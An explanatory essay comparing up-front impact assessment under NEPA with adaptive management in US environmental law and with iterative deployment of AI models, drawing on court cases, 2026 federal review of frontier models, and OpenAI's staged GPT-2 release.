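# Adaptive management and iterative deployment as alternatives to assessing AI before release

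## What are the two ways of learning what an AI system will do?

There are two ways to learn how an AI system will affect its users and everyone else. One is up-front assessment, which means studying the likely effects before anyone commits to releasing the system. The other is learning by deployment, in which the developer releases the system in steps, watches what happens and adjusts. The leading AI companies do some of both. People disagree about how much to rely on each, and about which harms are too serious to discover after release.

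Both approaches are older than modern AI. Up-front assessment has been part of US environmental law since 1970. Later in the 1970s, ecologists who managed forests and fisheries began to set out adaptive management as an alternative.

### The basic terms and a school lunch

Up-front assessment is the study of an action's likely effects, completed before anyone commits to it. For example, before a school serves a new lunch menu, the cook might check every recipe for allergens, work out the cost and ask some families what their children eat.

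The school could then serve the same menu to one year group for two weeks, then to half the school, then to everybody. AI developers do something similar in a staged release, when they gradually open one system to more users or loosen its restrictions. Meanwhile, the cook weighs the leftovers and the nurse logs stomach aches. For an AI system, the equivalent is post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting evidence on how a system behaves once it is in use, what people do with it and how it affects them.

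Besides weighing leftovers, the school has to be willing to drop a dish, because adaptive management means acting under uncertainty while monitoring the results and changing course according to what they show. A careful school would decide beforehand to drop a dish if a third of it comes back uneaten three days in a row. A measurable condition like this, set in advance and tied to a stated change of course, is called a trigger.

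Iterative deployment takes longer. The school brings in a new menu every term, drawing on what it learned from the last one. For AI developers, it means releasing systems in successive steps and using what they learn from each step to make the next one safer.

By serving lunch, the cook can learn in a day that ten-year-olds trade their lentils for chips, which she would never learn by studying in the kitchen. But nobody would serve peanuts to find out which children are allergic, because a fatal reaction is irreversible even if she then withdraws the menu.

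### Why NEPA puts prediction first

The National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, became US law on January 1, 1970, and more than 80 countries have since copied it in some form. A federal agency that proposes a major action, such as building a dam, must study the environmental effects before it acts. If those effects are likely to be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement that covers the foreseeable effects, unavoidable harm, alternatives (including doing nothing) and any irreversible commitment of resources. Other agencies and the public comment on a draft. The duty is procedural, so an agency that has properly examined the damage may still go ahead, as the US Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989).

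The steps come in this order because an agency that has already poured half the concrete is unlikely to weigh the alternatives with an open mind. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, found a milder form of this problem when it reviewed the law's first 25 years in *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997). Agencies sometimes consulted others only after they had effectively decided, and some treated the document as an end in itself. Most participants in the review thought adaptive management might work better where permanent damage was unlikely, a condition that matters a good deal for AI.

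NEPA covers federal actions, so it does not apply to a private company releasing software. A NEPA-style assessment of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) would state why the developer wants to release it and compare that plan with real alternatives, such as releasing it later, releasing it only to vetted customers, or not releasing it. It would forecast the effects on users, bystanders and society, taking into account the models already in use, and identify irreversible effects. Outsiders would comment on a draft, and the developer would have to respond to them before deciding.

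### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty facing both approaches in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is cheap to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time its effects are plain, firms, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission took the car's most serious problem to be the dust it threw up from untarred roads. People could already see the dust, and road builders could fix it, but the commissioners had no good way to foresee what a century of mass driving would do to cities.

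Supporters of up-front assessment address the first half of the dilemma by trying to learn more while the technology is still easy to change. Supporters of learning by deployment address the second half by trying to keep the technology changeable, so that what they learn after release is still useful. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and argued for choosing technologies that people can easily correct when they turn out badly.

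This supports iterative deployment, but only for releases that a developer can correct. The approach therefore seems reasonable for a hosted model, which runs on servers its provider controls, but poorly suited to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, copy and modify.

### What study can settle, and what only use can

How much the lack of early knowledge matters depends on the question. Some questions concern only the model, such as whether it can find a flaw in a given piece of software and write code that exploits it. A tester can set that task, run it a thousand times and have a reasonable answer within days. Testing reduces this kind of uncertainty, whereas learning the answer from real use would mean waiting for a break-in.

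Other questions concern what people will do with the model. Will students stop learning to write? Which jobs will employers stop filling? Will the model's skill at finding software flaws help attackers or defenders more? The answers depend on millions of choices that nobody has made yet, many of them reactions to other people's choices. Researchers should run small trials with a few hundred volunteers, but these cannot show how a whole labor market will respond. That uncertainty will shrink only as people use the model, which may take years.

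Testing before release and observing use after release each have advantages for finding rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million conversations. The chance that a test of 10,000 similar conversations catches it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 percent. A service handling 100 million conversations a day would produce the failure about 100 times daily, though the developer learns nothing from these failures unless somebody notices them. Testers who know what they are looking for can do far better than random sampling by steering the model toward the failure, but they can't do this for failures that nobody has thought of.

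A fair part of the disagreement between the two camps comes from having different harms in mind. People worried that a model could help build a biological weapon will want it studied before release, because tests can at least partly measure that capability and nobody can undo the harm. People worried about cheating in schools will see less point in holding a system back for tests, because the effect hardly exists until students have the system.

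### How much up-front review exists in late 2026

No US federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Developers do much of the pre-release assessment themselves, and the usual public record is a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has chapters on the model's biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, on safeguards, and on OpenAI's internal use of the model. This is serious study of a few severe dangers, but OpenAI both writes the card and decides how to act on it.

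The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. The testing focuses on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

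On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The public may get the model later still. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

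An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and Trump declined to sign it. Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two versions. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that the White House adviser David Sacks secured the shorter window and the voluntary form while others pushed for a mandatory one. Another law firm, WilmerHale, interprets the order in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* as giving the government no veto and leaving developers in control of the release date. It also considers the order much less prescriptive than the rules in the European Union and China.

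Within weeks, it became less clear whether review was voluntary or compulsory. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on June 24 that the White House was pressing Meta to join a voluntary review to which OpenAI, Google and others already submitted models. Two days later, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request. Within hours, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). By announcing an approval, Anthropic was treating the review as something close to a permit. Davis Wright Tremaine had raised this possibility by asking whether the government would use early access to impose "soft mandates".

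The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) describes the main terms based on their accounts. The framework excludes open models. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and officials from several parts of the administration share the review. Officials encouraged companies to send models that are as close to final as possible.

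Testing a nearly finished model gives the best picture of what the public will get, but by then the developer has spent the money and probably chosen a release date. The Council on Environmental Quality criticized similarly late consultation in 1997. Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because developers are least able to take back those releases.

People who agree on little else objected to the secrecy. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objects that a rulebook only tech companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead place oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. The White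 House had still not published its own framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that the framework also has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that models cause before release. A breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had made the omission conspicuous. Such incidents are a problem for both approaches, because each treats release as the start of exposure. In October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

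By then the White House had also turned to the companies' internal controls. On September 29 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". The accord sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Under deadlines set in December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

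Outside testers in Britain may be losing access to new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the two companies would not give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body.

A frontier model from a US company can therefore reach the public after its maker's own tests and perhaps a month of confidential government review focused on hacking, with no federal requirement to study its wider effects. Whether that is enough depends on what each approach reveals and whether it does so while someone can still act on it. A month may well be long enough to learn whether a model can break into a bank's servers, but it is far too short to learn how the model affects schooling. A year of use would reveal more about that, though the knowledge would help only if schools could still change course.

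## How does adaptive management work in environmental law, and how well has it worked?

Environmental agencies have practiced adaptive management, at least in name, for more than forty years, so it has a much longer record than iterative deployment. The method is sound in theory, and US courts have mostly accepted it. But few agencies have carried it out in full, and even when their monitoring was good, agencies often did not change what they were doing in response.

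### Holling, Walters and the deliberate experiment

The Canadian ecologist C.S. Holling and several colleagues set out the idea in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), reacting against the kind of study that NEPA requires. Ruhl and Fischman explain in *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010) that Holling's group thought ecosystems were too changeable for such studies. The group wanted managers to set goals, build a model of the forest or fishery, act, monitor the results and adjust, which Holling thought was "not really much more than common sense".

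Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who had worked with Holling, made the idea more demanding in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986) by asking managers to treat their policies as experiments. Researchers now distinguish between passive and active adaptive management. In the passive form, managers follow the policy that looks best under their current model, watch what happens and revise the model. In the active form, they choose some actions partly to learn from the results, for example by managing similar sites differently.

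The distinction matters because managers may learn nothing by watching alone. Suppose the managers of a salmon river have two models. In the first, the river would support far more fish if the fleet left more of them to spawn. In the second, the spawning grounds are already full. Both models predict that, at today's catch, about a million fish will return each year, so managers who keep the catch where it is could count fish for thirty years without learning which model is right. Halving the catch for a few seasons would give the fishing crews poor seasons, but it would help the managers tell the models apart, because the first might then predict 1.8 million fish and the second still a million. If the managers begin with 40 percent confidence in the first model, and the count they get is four times as likely under the first model as under the second, their confidence should rise to (0.4 ×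 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or about 73 percent.

*Adaptive Management*, the US Department of the Interior's technical guide (Williams, Szaro and Shapiro 2009), builds this kind of updating into a nine-step cycle. Managers write down competing models before they act, then gain confidence in whichever model predicts best. This separates the method from trial and error, in which managers simply drop a policy that has failed. The guide says that agencies seldom practice adaptive management, although many of their plans call for it.

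Agencies usually practice what Ruhl and Fischman call "a/m-lite" instead, a watered-down version of adaptive management that is closer to ad hoc contingency planning. An agency approves a project, promises to monitor it and says it will respond if necessary. Most of the disputes below are about whether a particular plan amounted to more than that.

### Why it fits badly with NEPA

NEPA requires an agency to finish its analysis before it acts, while adaptive management is based on the idea that some of the analysis has to come later. Glicksman and Page (2022), in *Adaptive Management and NEPA*, describe two problems this causes. An agency that studies a project only once may find that its assumptions no longer match conditions on the ground, but if it keeps changing course, it may have to restart the study each time, with new public comments and perhaps a new lawsuit. They cite the law professor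 Eric Biber, who argues that the burden of all this review discourages agencies from revisiting their decisions, which adaptive management requires them to do.

The Council on Environmental Quality described part of the problem in its 1997 review. Agencies predicted a project's effects, chose measures to mitigate (reduce or offset) the harm, and went ahead. Protecting the environment then depended entirely on the accuracy of the predictions. The NEPA Task Force, a group of federal employees, addressed this in *Modernizing NEPA Implementation* (2003) after interviewing agencies and receiving comments from more than 650 respondents. It wanted agencies to move from "predict, mitigate and implement" to "predict, mitigate, implement, monitor, and adapt".

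The Task Force had expected agencies to know about this cycle, but it was new to many of the people who wrote impact statements. Some agencies used the term "adaptive management" for a series of ordinary reviews, in which they acted, did some research and then began a new study whenever they wanted to change anything. Agencies also did not typically collect long-term data on their projects' environmental effects.

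The Task Force's solution was for agencies to study possible later changes at the start. An agency that has already analyzed the effects of closing a road or moving a herd can later do either without a new impact statement. Several commenters worried that agencies would use adaptive management to avoid thinking about effects in advance. The Task Force replied that the "predict" step must cover the later actions too. Done properly, the method therefore requires more prediction than an ordinary impact statement, because the agency has to forecast the effects of actions it may never take.

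### How an adaptive impact statement works

An agency that follows this approach goes through roughly these steps:

1. It states what it wants to achieve in terms that it can measure, such as the height of the grass left after grazing.
2. For each alternative, it describes the initial action, the later actions it might take and the monitoring it will carry out.
3. It predicts the environmental effects of all of these, including the monitoring, since fieldwork can disturb wildlife. The Task Force offered two ways to handle a long list of later actions. An agency can analyze the most and least intrusive, so that everything else falls between them, or it can analyze each one separately when there are only a few.
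4. It says under what conditions it would move from the initial action to a later one.
5. It publishes a draft, so that the public can object to the later actions as well as the first one, and then issues a formal decision.
6. It monitors. If the results meet one of the conditions, it takes the later action and may need only a short memo to the file. If it wants to do something outside the range it studied, it needs a new or supplemental study.

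Two cases in Glicksman and Page's survey illustrate this. In Minnesota, the Forest Service chose a snowmobile route beside a wilderness area and said it would close the trail and build another if it could not keep other vehicles off or if use caused too much damage. It had studied both routes in detail beforehand. In Idaho, the Forest Service allowed sheep grazing and at first promised only to monitor the results. A court found this inadequate because the impact statement did not explain how. The agency then wrote a supplement that named the conditions it would check each year, the sites where it would check them, and the changes it would make if the range did not improve, such as a different grazing season, fewer animals or closed areas. The court accepted the revised version in 2011.

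This procedure works best when the agency can already describe what it is uncertain about. The Forest Service did not know whether the snowmobile trail would attract other vehicles, but it had identified the possibility. If monitoring had found a quite different harm, the agency would have had no prepared response and would have needed to do an ordinary study with the trail already built.

Glicksman and Page think agencies can comply with NEPA and still manage adaptively if their plans contain clear goals, baseline data on conditions before the project, triggers, monitoring and prepared responses. They also want agencies to announce early that they intend to use adaptive management, and to consult other agencies and the public. Without baseline data, nobody can tell whether a fall in numbers is unusual. Monitoring is little use if it tracks the wrong thing, as the Fish and Wildlife Service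 found when it tried to end federal protection for Yellowstone's grizzly bears. A court ruled against the Service in 2011 because its monitoring program, though intensive, was not designed to respond to the threat at issue, a decline in the bears' food.

### Gas wells, elk and a small fish

*Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* is the leading case in which an adaptive plan survived a court challenge. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the American West, had approved the Atlantic Rim gas project in southern Wyoming. According to the opinion by Chief Judge Sentelle (2010) of the federal appeals court in Washington, the project covered more than 270,000 acres and was expected to add about 2,000 wells over 30 to 50 years. Conservation groups argued that the Bureau had put off the hard decisions about how to protect wildlife.

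The court disagreed. According to Hart, Glicksman and Peyronnin's *Adaptive Management and NEPA in the Courts*, the Bureau had written performance goals such as keeping migration routes open, protective measures for every well, and another thirteen pages of specific measures for officials to consider each time a company applied to drill. The judges held that NEPA does not require unchangeable plans for a project lasting decades.

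But the plan was looser than that summary suggests. A review team still had to develop the numerical criteria for judging whether the project met its goals, and nothing in the wildlife data automatically stopped the drilling. Hart and colleagues note that the court did not discuss triggers, because each new application to drill in effect prompted officials to consider protective measures.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), the court reached the opposite result. The case concerned the delta smelt, a small fish threatened by the pumps that move water out of the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta in California. The Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that pumping could continue, relying partly on an adaptive scheme with criteria for each month, including water temperature and the presence of spawning females. If conditions met one of the criteria, a working group of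 experts would decide whether to convene and, if it did, whether to recommend a change such as less pumping. A team of managers could then reject the recommendation.

California's water department defended this flexibility. It said that smelt numbers swung widely for poorly understood reasons and that automatic responses would make the scheme too rigid. The trigger for young fish caught at the pumps in May and June was zero, and the department did not want to call a meeting every time one was caught. The court accepted that the agencies had to follow the process, but it found "no definite, certain, or enforceable measures" in the scheme, which never required them to protect any fish.

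Hart and colleagues say roughly that courts uphold specific plans and reject vague ones, which explains many of the cases. In 2006, for example, a court rejected the Army Corps of Engineers' plan for dredging New York Harbor because the Corps had set no standards for judging its monitoring data and named no other dredging method it could switch to. But a 2014 ruling complicates the comparison with the smelt case. The court upheld a plan for oil and gas drilling near an elk herd in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The plan had seven measurable standards, but if the herd fell below one of them, a team would meet, as in the smelt plan, and decide whether to adopt any of six protective measures.

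| Plan | What prompted a review | What had to happen next | Main law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Rim gas wells | Each application to drill | Officials considered a list of measures, on top of fixed ones | NEPA | Upheld, 2010 |
| Powder River elk | The herd or its habitat fell below a set standard | A team decided whether to adopt one of six measures | NEPA | Upheld, 2014 |
| Delta smelt | Monthly conditions at or near the pumps | A group decided whether to meet and what to recommend; managers could refuse | Endangered Species Act | Rejected, 2007 |

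The elk plan was more specific than the smelt plan, but the more important difference between the cases was the legal standard. NEPA only requires agencies to follow a procedure. Under the Endangered Species Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service had to show that the pumps would not jeopardize the smelt's survival, so it could count only on measures that were reasonably certain to happen. A plan that leaves later action optional can therefore satisfy NEPA but violate the Endangered Species Act. NEPA alone has never required a plan to set conditions under which a project must stop, so an AI rule modeled only on NEPA would not require them either.

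Courts have also stopped agencies from using adaptive management to avoid review under NEPA. The Bureau of Land Management dropped its protections for the red tree vole, a small rodent of the northwestern forests, and then approved timber sales without surveying for voles. It argued that its forest plan was adaptive, but an appeals court ruled in 2006 that dropping the protections was a new decision that contradicted the agencies' earlier scientific analysis and needed its own review.

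### What the law still requires

Most of these cases arose under regulations written by the Council on Environmental Quality. In February 2025, following an executive order, the Council withdrew all of these regulations, effective April 11. Glicksman and Page point out that neither the 1978 regulations nor the 2020 rewrite required or even mentioned adaptive management, so the withdrawal had a limited effect on it. But the regulations had given monitoring some force by requiring agencies to carry out any mitigation they had committed to in a decision, and to supplement an impact statement when significant new information appeared.

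The departments then rewrote their own procedures. Since 2008, Interior had encouraged its bureaus by regulation to use adaptive management where long-term effects were uncertain, and had told them to analyze the options they might later adopt. In July 2025 Interior removed most of its NEPA regulations and put its procedures in a handbook, which it can revise more easily. The Department of Agriculture replaced the Forest Service's separate regulations with one set for the whole department.

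The statute still requires agencies to study major actions in advance, but it doesn't prevent them from writing adaptive plans. Amendments that Congress passed in 2023 help a little by letting an agency rely on a broad study of a whole program for five years unless substantial new circumstances arise. After five years, the agency must check that the analysis still holds. But the amendments also generally limit an impact statement to 150 pages, not counting appendices, and two years of work, which leaves less room to analyze a long list of later actions.

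The Supreme Court has made NEPA cases harder for challengers to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned a proposed 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The justices ruled 8–0 for the railway. They told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies about how much detail a study needs, and held that the agency did not have to examine the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells and refineries at either end of the line. The Court added that a flawed impact statement does not necessarily mean a court should overturn the project's approval.

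An adaptive plan with little detail is therefore probably safer in court now than in 2022, when Glicksman and Page could recommend precise triggers partly as a way to avoid losing lawsuits. Outsiders may also struggle to enforce a plan after its approval. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that courts can order an agency to take only specific actions that the law requires, and that a statement in a land-use plan about future monitoring does not normally create such a requirement. The firmest commitments today are those that agencies write into permits and leases, or that a law such as the Endangered Species Act requires.

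### How often anyone has done it

Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer tried to count real examples in *Adaptive Management of Biological Systems* (2013). Their search of the scientific literature on biodiversity and ecosystems returned 1,336 articles. Only 61 of these described a project as adaptive management, and they covered 54 separate projects. Only 13 of the 54 had published monitoring data. Most of those 13 were short, and they varied enormously in whether they compared different actions or used an explicit model.

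The count probably misses some good work, since a refuge manager who learns something useful has little reason to write a journal article about it. But people are more likely to publish successes than failures, so the true proportion could also be worse.

Walters reached a similar conclusion in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007). He knew of more than 100 attempts, on problems ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. He counted most as failures because nobody ever carried out the management experiment, and the handful that did had serious trouble with monitoring. His standard was strict because he was looking for active adaptive management, so a passive program that improved a fishery could still count as a failure. But as one of the method's founders, he had good reason to want it to work.

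Ruhl and Fischman looked at court opinions instead. They found that judges were enthusiastic about the theory but often "underwhelmed" by how agencies applied it. Plans for large areas held up better than plans for small ones, and the method also suited agencies that did one broad study and then shorter ones for each site. Even a well-designed adaptive procedure could not replace evidence that a plan would meet legal standards. Some years later, Hart and colleagues looked at a larger set of cases and reported that agencies won more often than they lost. These surveys cover only plans that somebody challenged, and because courts judge the plan as written, a ruling that upholds one doesn't show whether the animals it covers, such as elk, did well.

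### Drilling at the Pinedale Anticline

The Pinedale Anticline is a gas field in western Wyoming where mule deer and pronghorn spend the winter and sage grouse gather each spring to mate. It covers about 198,000 acres, and the Bureau of Land Management manages roughly 80 percent of it, according to midpage's summary of *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2011), a later lawsuit by the group that challenged Atlantic Rim. In 2000 the Bureau approved large-scale drilling under a plan with buffers around the grouse's mating grounds, seasonal limits on drilling, and a process it called Adaptive Environmental Management. A working group of residents, companies and officials was to review the monitoring results and recommend changes.

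The process stalled almost at once. An energy company sued, arguing that the working group violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside groups that federal agencies create to advise them. The Bureau had to re-establish the group under that law, and the group did not begin working in earnest until 2004. Williams and colleagues now tell managers to check this law before they start.

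Companies drilled without waiting for the group. Development sped up after 2000, and the Bureau granted exceptions to the seasonal limits while wildlife populations declined. In 2006 the *Washington Post* reported that a biologist had quit the Bureau's Pinedale office because he and his colleagues had to spend nearly all their time on drilling requests. Later that year the *Post* reported that the Bureau had admitted in an internal assessment to neglecting its commitments to monitor and limit the harm to wildlife and air.

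In 2008 the Bureau adopted a new plan, which allowed up to 4,399 wells on as many as 600 sites. The plan contained real improvements. Companies agreed to concentrate their drilling and to pay into a fund for monitoring and mitigation, and the plan had numerical triggers, including a 15 percent decline in mule deer. The deer population had fallen by that much within about two years, but drilling continued. The plan called first for steps such as protecting or improving habitat elsewhere, and for changes to the companies' operations last.

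The conservation group sued over both the 2000 and 2008 decisions, but the D.C. Circuit (2011) affirmed judgment for the Bureau. According to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2011), the record supported the Bureau's finding that the 2008 plan would prevent "unnecessary or undue degradation", the test in the law that governs its land.

Scientists did eventually learn a great deal from Pinedale. Hall Sawyer and colleagues, in *Mule Deer and Energy Development* (2017), analyzed 17 years of location data from 187 deer. The deer did not get used to the wells, though many people had hoped they would. Over 15 years of development, they stayed on average 913 meters farther from well sites than before drilling, and their numbers fell by 36 percent, even though hunters were taking 45 percent fewer. Drilling may not account for the whole decline,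 since weather and other pressures also affect deer. But the study answered a question that officials could only guess at when they prepared the original impact statement.

Monitors near the gas fields also recorded unexpectedly high ozone in winter, when sunlight reflecting off the snow drove reactions between pollutants from the fields. High ozone is usually a summer problem in big cities. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency declared that the area failed the national ozone standard. Scientists had barely known that ozone could reach such levels in the countryside in winter, so a longer study in 1999 would probably not have predicted it.

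Pinedale thus gives little support for relying on prediction alone. Monitoring revealed what the deer would do and how the ozone formed, but these findings were poorly connected to decisions. By the time anyone knew, the companies had drilled the wells and built the roads, and the Bureau had no prepared response that would slow them down.

### Floods from Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River in Arizona, is a more encouraging example. Since its completion in the 1960s, the dam has trapped most of the sand that used to build beaches and sandbars downstream in the Grand Canyon. It also releases cold, clear water, which suits trout better than native fish such as the humpback chub. In 1992 Congress told the Interior Department to run the dam in a way that protected the canyon, and in 1997 Interior set up an adaptive management program with a committee representing states, tribes,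 electricity users and environmental groups.

The year before, dam operators had opened the gates for a week to imitate a natural flood. Sandbars grew, but much of the new sand washed away within months. The river was quickly carrying away most of the sand from tributaries, which researchers had assumed would build up on the riverbed over several years until a flood lifted it, and the 1996 flood had taken much of its sand from existing bars. Floods therefore seemed likely to work better soon after a tributary had delivered fresh sand. Operators tried this timing in 2004 and 2008, and in 2012 Interior adopted a standing procedure that allowed a flood when the Paria River had delivered enough new sand. Operators held five autumn floods between 2012 and 2018, and many of the sandbars grew.

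This is close to what Walters had in mind. Managers made a prediction, tested it with a deliberate action, found it was wrong and changed the policy. Some other experiments were harder to interpret. Between 2003 and 2006, crews removed more than 19,000 rainbow trout from a stretch of river to help the chub. Trout became much scarcer there, but they also declined in a stretch where nobody had removed them. The water had also been warming, because a drought had lowered the reservoir. Chub numbers rose, but nobody could say with much confidence how much of the increase the removals had caused.

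The program has many critics, including Sandra Zellmer and Lance Gunderson, whom Glicksman and Page cite. They object that it doesn't specify when managers must use what they learn to change how they run the dam. They also blame Congress for not choosing between conflicting goals. Water that bypasses the turbines to build sandbars, for example, generates no electricity. Even the procedure that ties floods to new sand leaves the final decision to the Interior Department. In 2021 there was enough new sand for a flood, but officials held off because the reservoir was so low.

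Several differences probably explain why Glen Canyon still did much better than Pinedale. A dam operator can open the gates and close them a week later, losing some power generation, while gas drilling is much harder to reverse. The dam also had a single operator, a dedicated research center and steady money from power sales. Because the dam was already built, its managers could experiment without a new investment depending on the results. However, the program does not restore the canyon to its condition before the dam, and it was never meant to decide whether the dam should exist.

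### Why it goes wrong

Walters blamed three things for most of the failures: agencies lacked the money for enough monitoring, decision makers would not admit how uncertain they were, and few people were willing to do the hard work of organizing an experiment. Funding is a problem because agencies get their budgets year by year, while deer or trees may take decades to respond. Williams and colleagues warn that federal law generally bars an agency from committing money that Congress has not yet provided, so a thirty-year monitoring plan depends partly on future funding that may not come.

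Managers' reluctance to experiment is also easy to understand. A manager who deliberately tries different policies in different places admits that at least one of them may be wrong, and some people will have to live under that policy. The loss of a season's catch or a week's electricity is definite, while the knowledge comes later and often benefits someone else.

Then there are the vague triggers. The legal scholar Holly Doremus argues that agencies can use adaptive management as a "smokescreen" for political deals, reassuring the public that they can correct any harm later without committing themselves to do it. This is harsh, but it fits Pinedale between 2000 and 2008 rather well. It also suggests that clearer triggers are only part of the answer, since the 2008 plan had a perfectly clear one for deer. The response has to be something that would actually hurt the people causing the harm,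 or at least slow them down. (Whether AI developers could bind themselves in this way is a later question.)

Defenders reasonably reply that hardly anyone has tried adaptive management in full. Williams and colleagues think many failures came from using the method where it was unsuitable, for instance where the parties disagreed about goals or could not change course. Ruhl and Fischman believe that even a/m-lite can work if agencies are more disciplined about it. Poor follow-up also does not make a one-time forecast accurate, and Westgate and colleagues, after counting all those missing projects, still saw no "viable, or clearly superior framework" for managing ecosystems under uncertainty.

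The reply is convincing as a defense of the theory, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to approve a project based on a promise to monitor and adapt. That person has to expect the version of adaptive management that agencies usually deliver. After forty years, the failure to do it properly is evidence about the method itself, particularly when the same financial and political pressures keep causing that failure.

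The regulation of duck hunting is probably the best exception. Since 1995 the Fish and Wildlife Service has set hunting rules for mallards by comparing several models of how the population responds to hunting and breeding conditions. Each year it counts the ducks, gives more weight to the models that predicted the count best, and uses the new weights to choose the next season's rules. The goal is agreed and measurable, the surveys have long-standing support, and the results arrive before the next decision is due. The Service can also correct a mistake in one year's rules when it sets the next year's.

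## What do AI developers mean by iterative deployment?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its approach as iterative deployment, a term that has been used for different practices. In 2019 OpenAI published larger and larger versions of a model that anyone could download and keep. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were selling access to hosted models and letting some customers do more with them than others. Developers now learn far more from each release than OpenAI did in 2019, but they still seldom say in advance what finding would make them stop.

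### GPT-2, in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write a few coherent paragraphs, which was impressive at the time. OpenAI published only the smallest version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and wasn't sure it was right. It also knew that other researchers could build the same thing, so it could only hope to gain some time.

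| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Why OpenAI went this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It feared misuse of the full model and wanted time for discussion |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar, and the risk seemed much lower than with the full model |
| August | 774 million | Partners were still studying the full model, and their findings could change the plan |
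| November | 1.5 billion | The full model seemed only slightly more convincing than the August one, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger models privately with research partners. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2's news articles. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72 percent of one group judged them credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. When the Cornell team later asked people to score the credibility of each model's text out of 10, the May model got 6.07, the August model 6.72 and the full model 6.91, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own material) to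 write propaganda for four ideologies.

OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, a website that received 10,000 articles, 100 of them by GPT-2, would flag 95 of the GPT-2 articles and 495 written by people. OpenAI had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

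Most of these findings came from researchers studying the model in private, and public use revealed little except that there was no obvious misuse. In effect, OpenAI was using a staged release to make time for up-front assessment. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) similarly describes the purpose as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

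OpenAI's use of the Cornell scores is less convincing. It took the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model, although the gain since May was more than four times as large. If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, every increase could look small even when the total increase is large.

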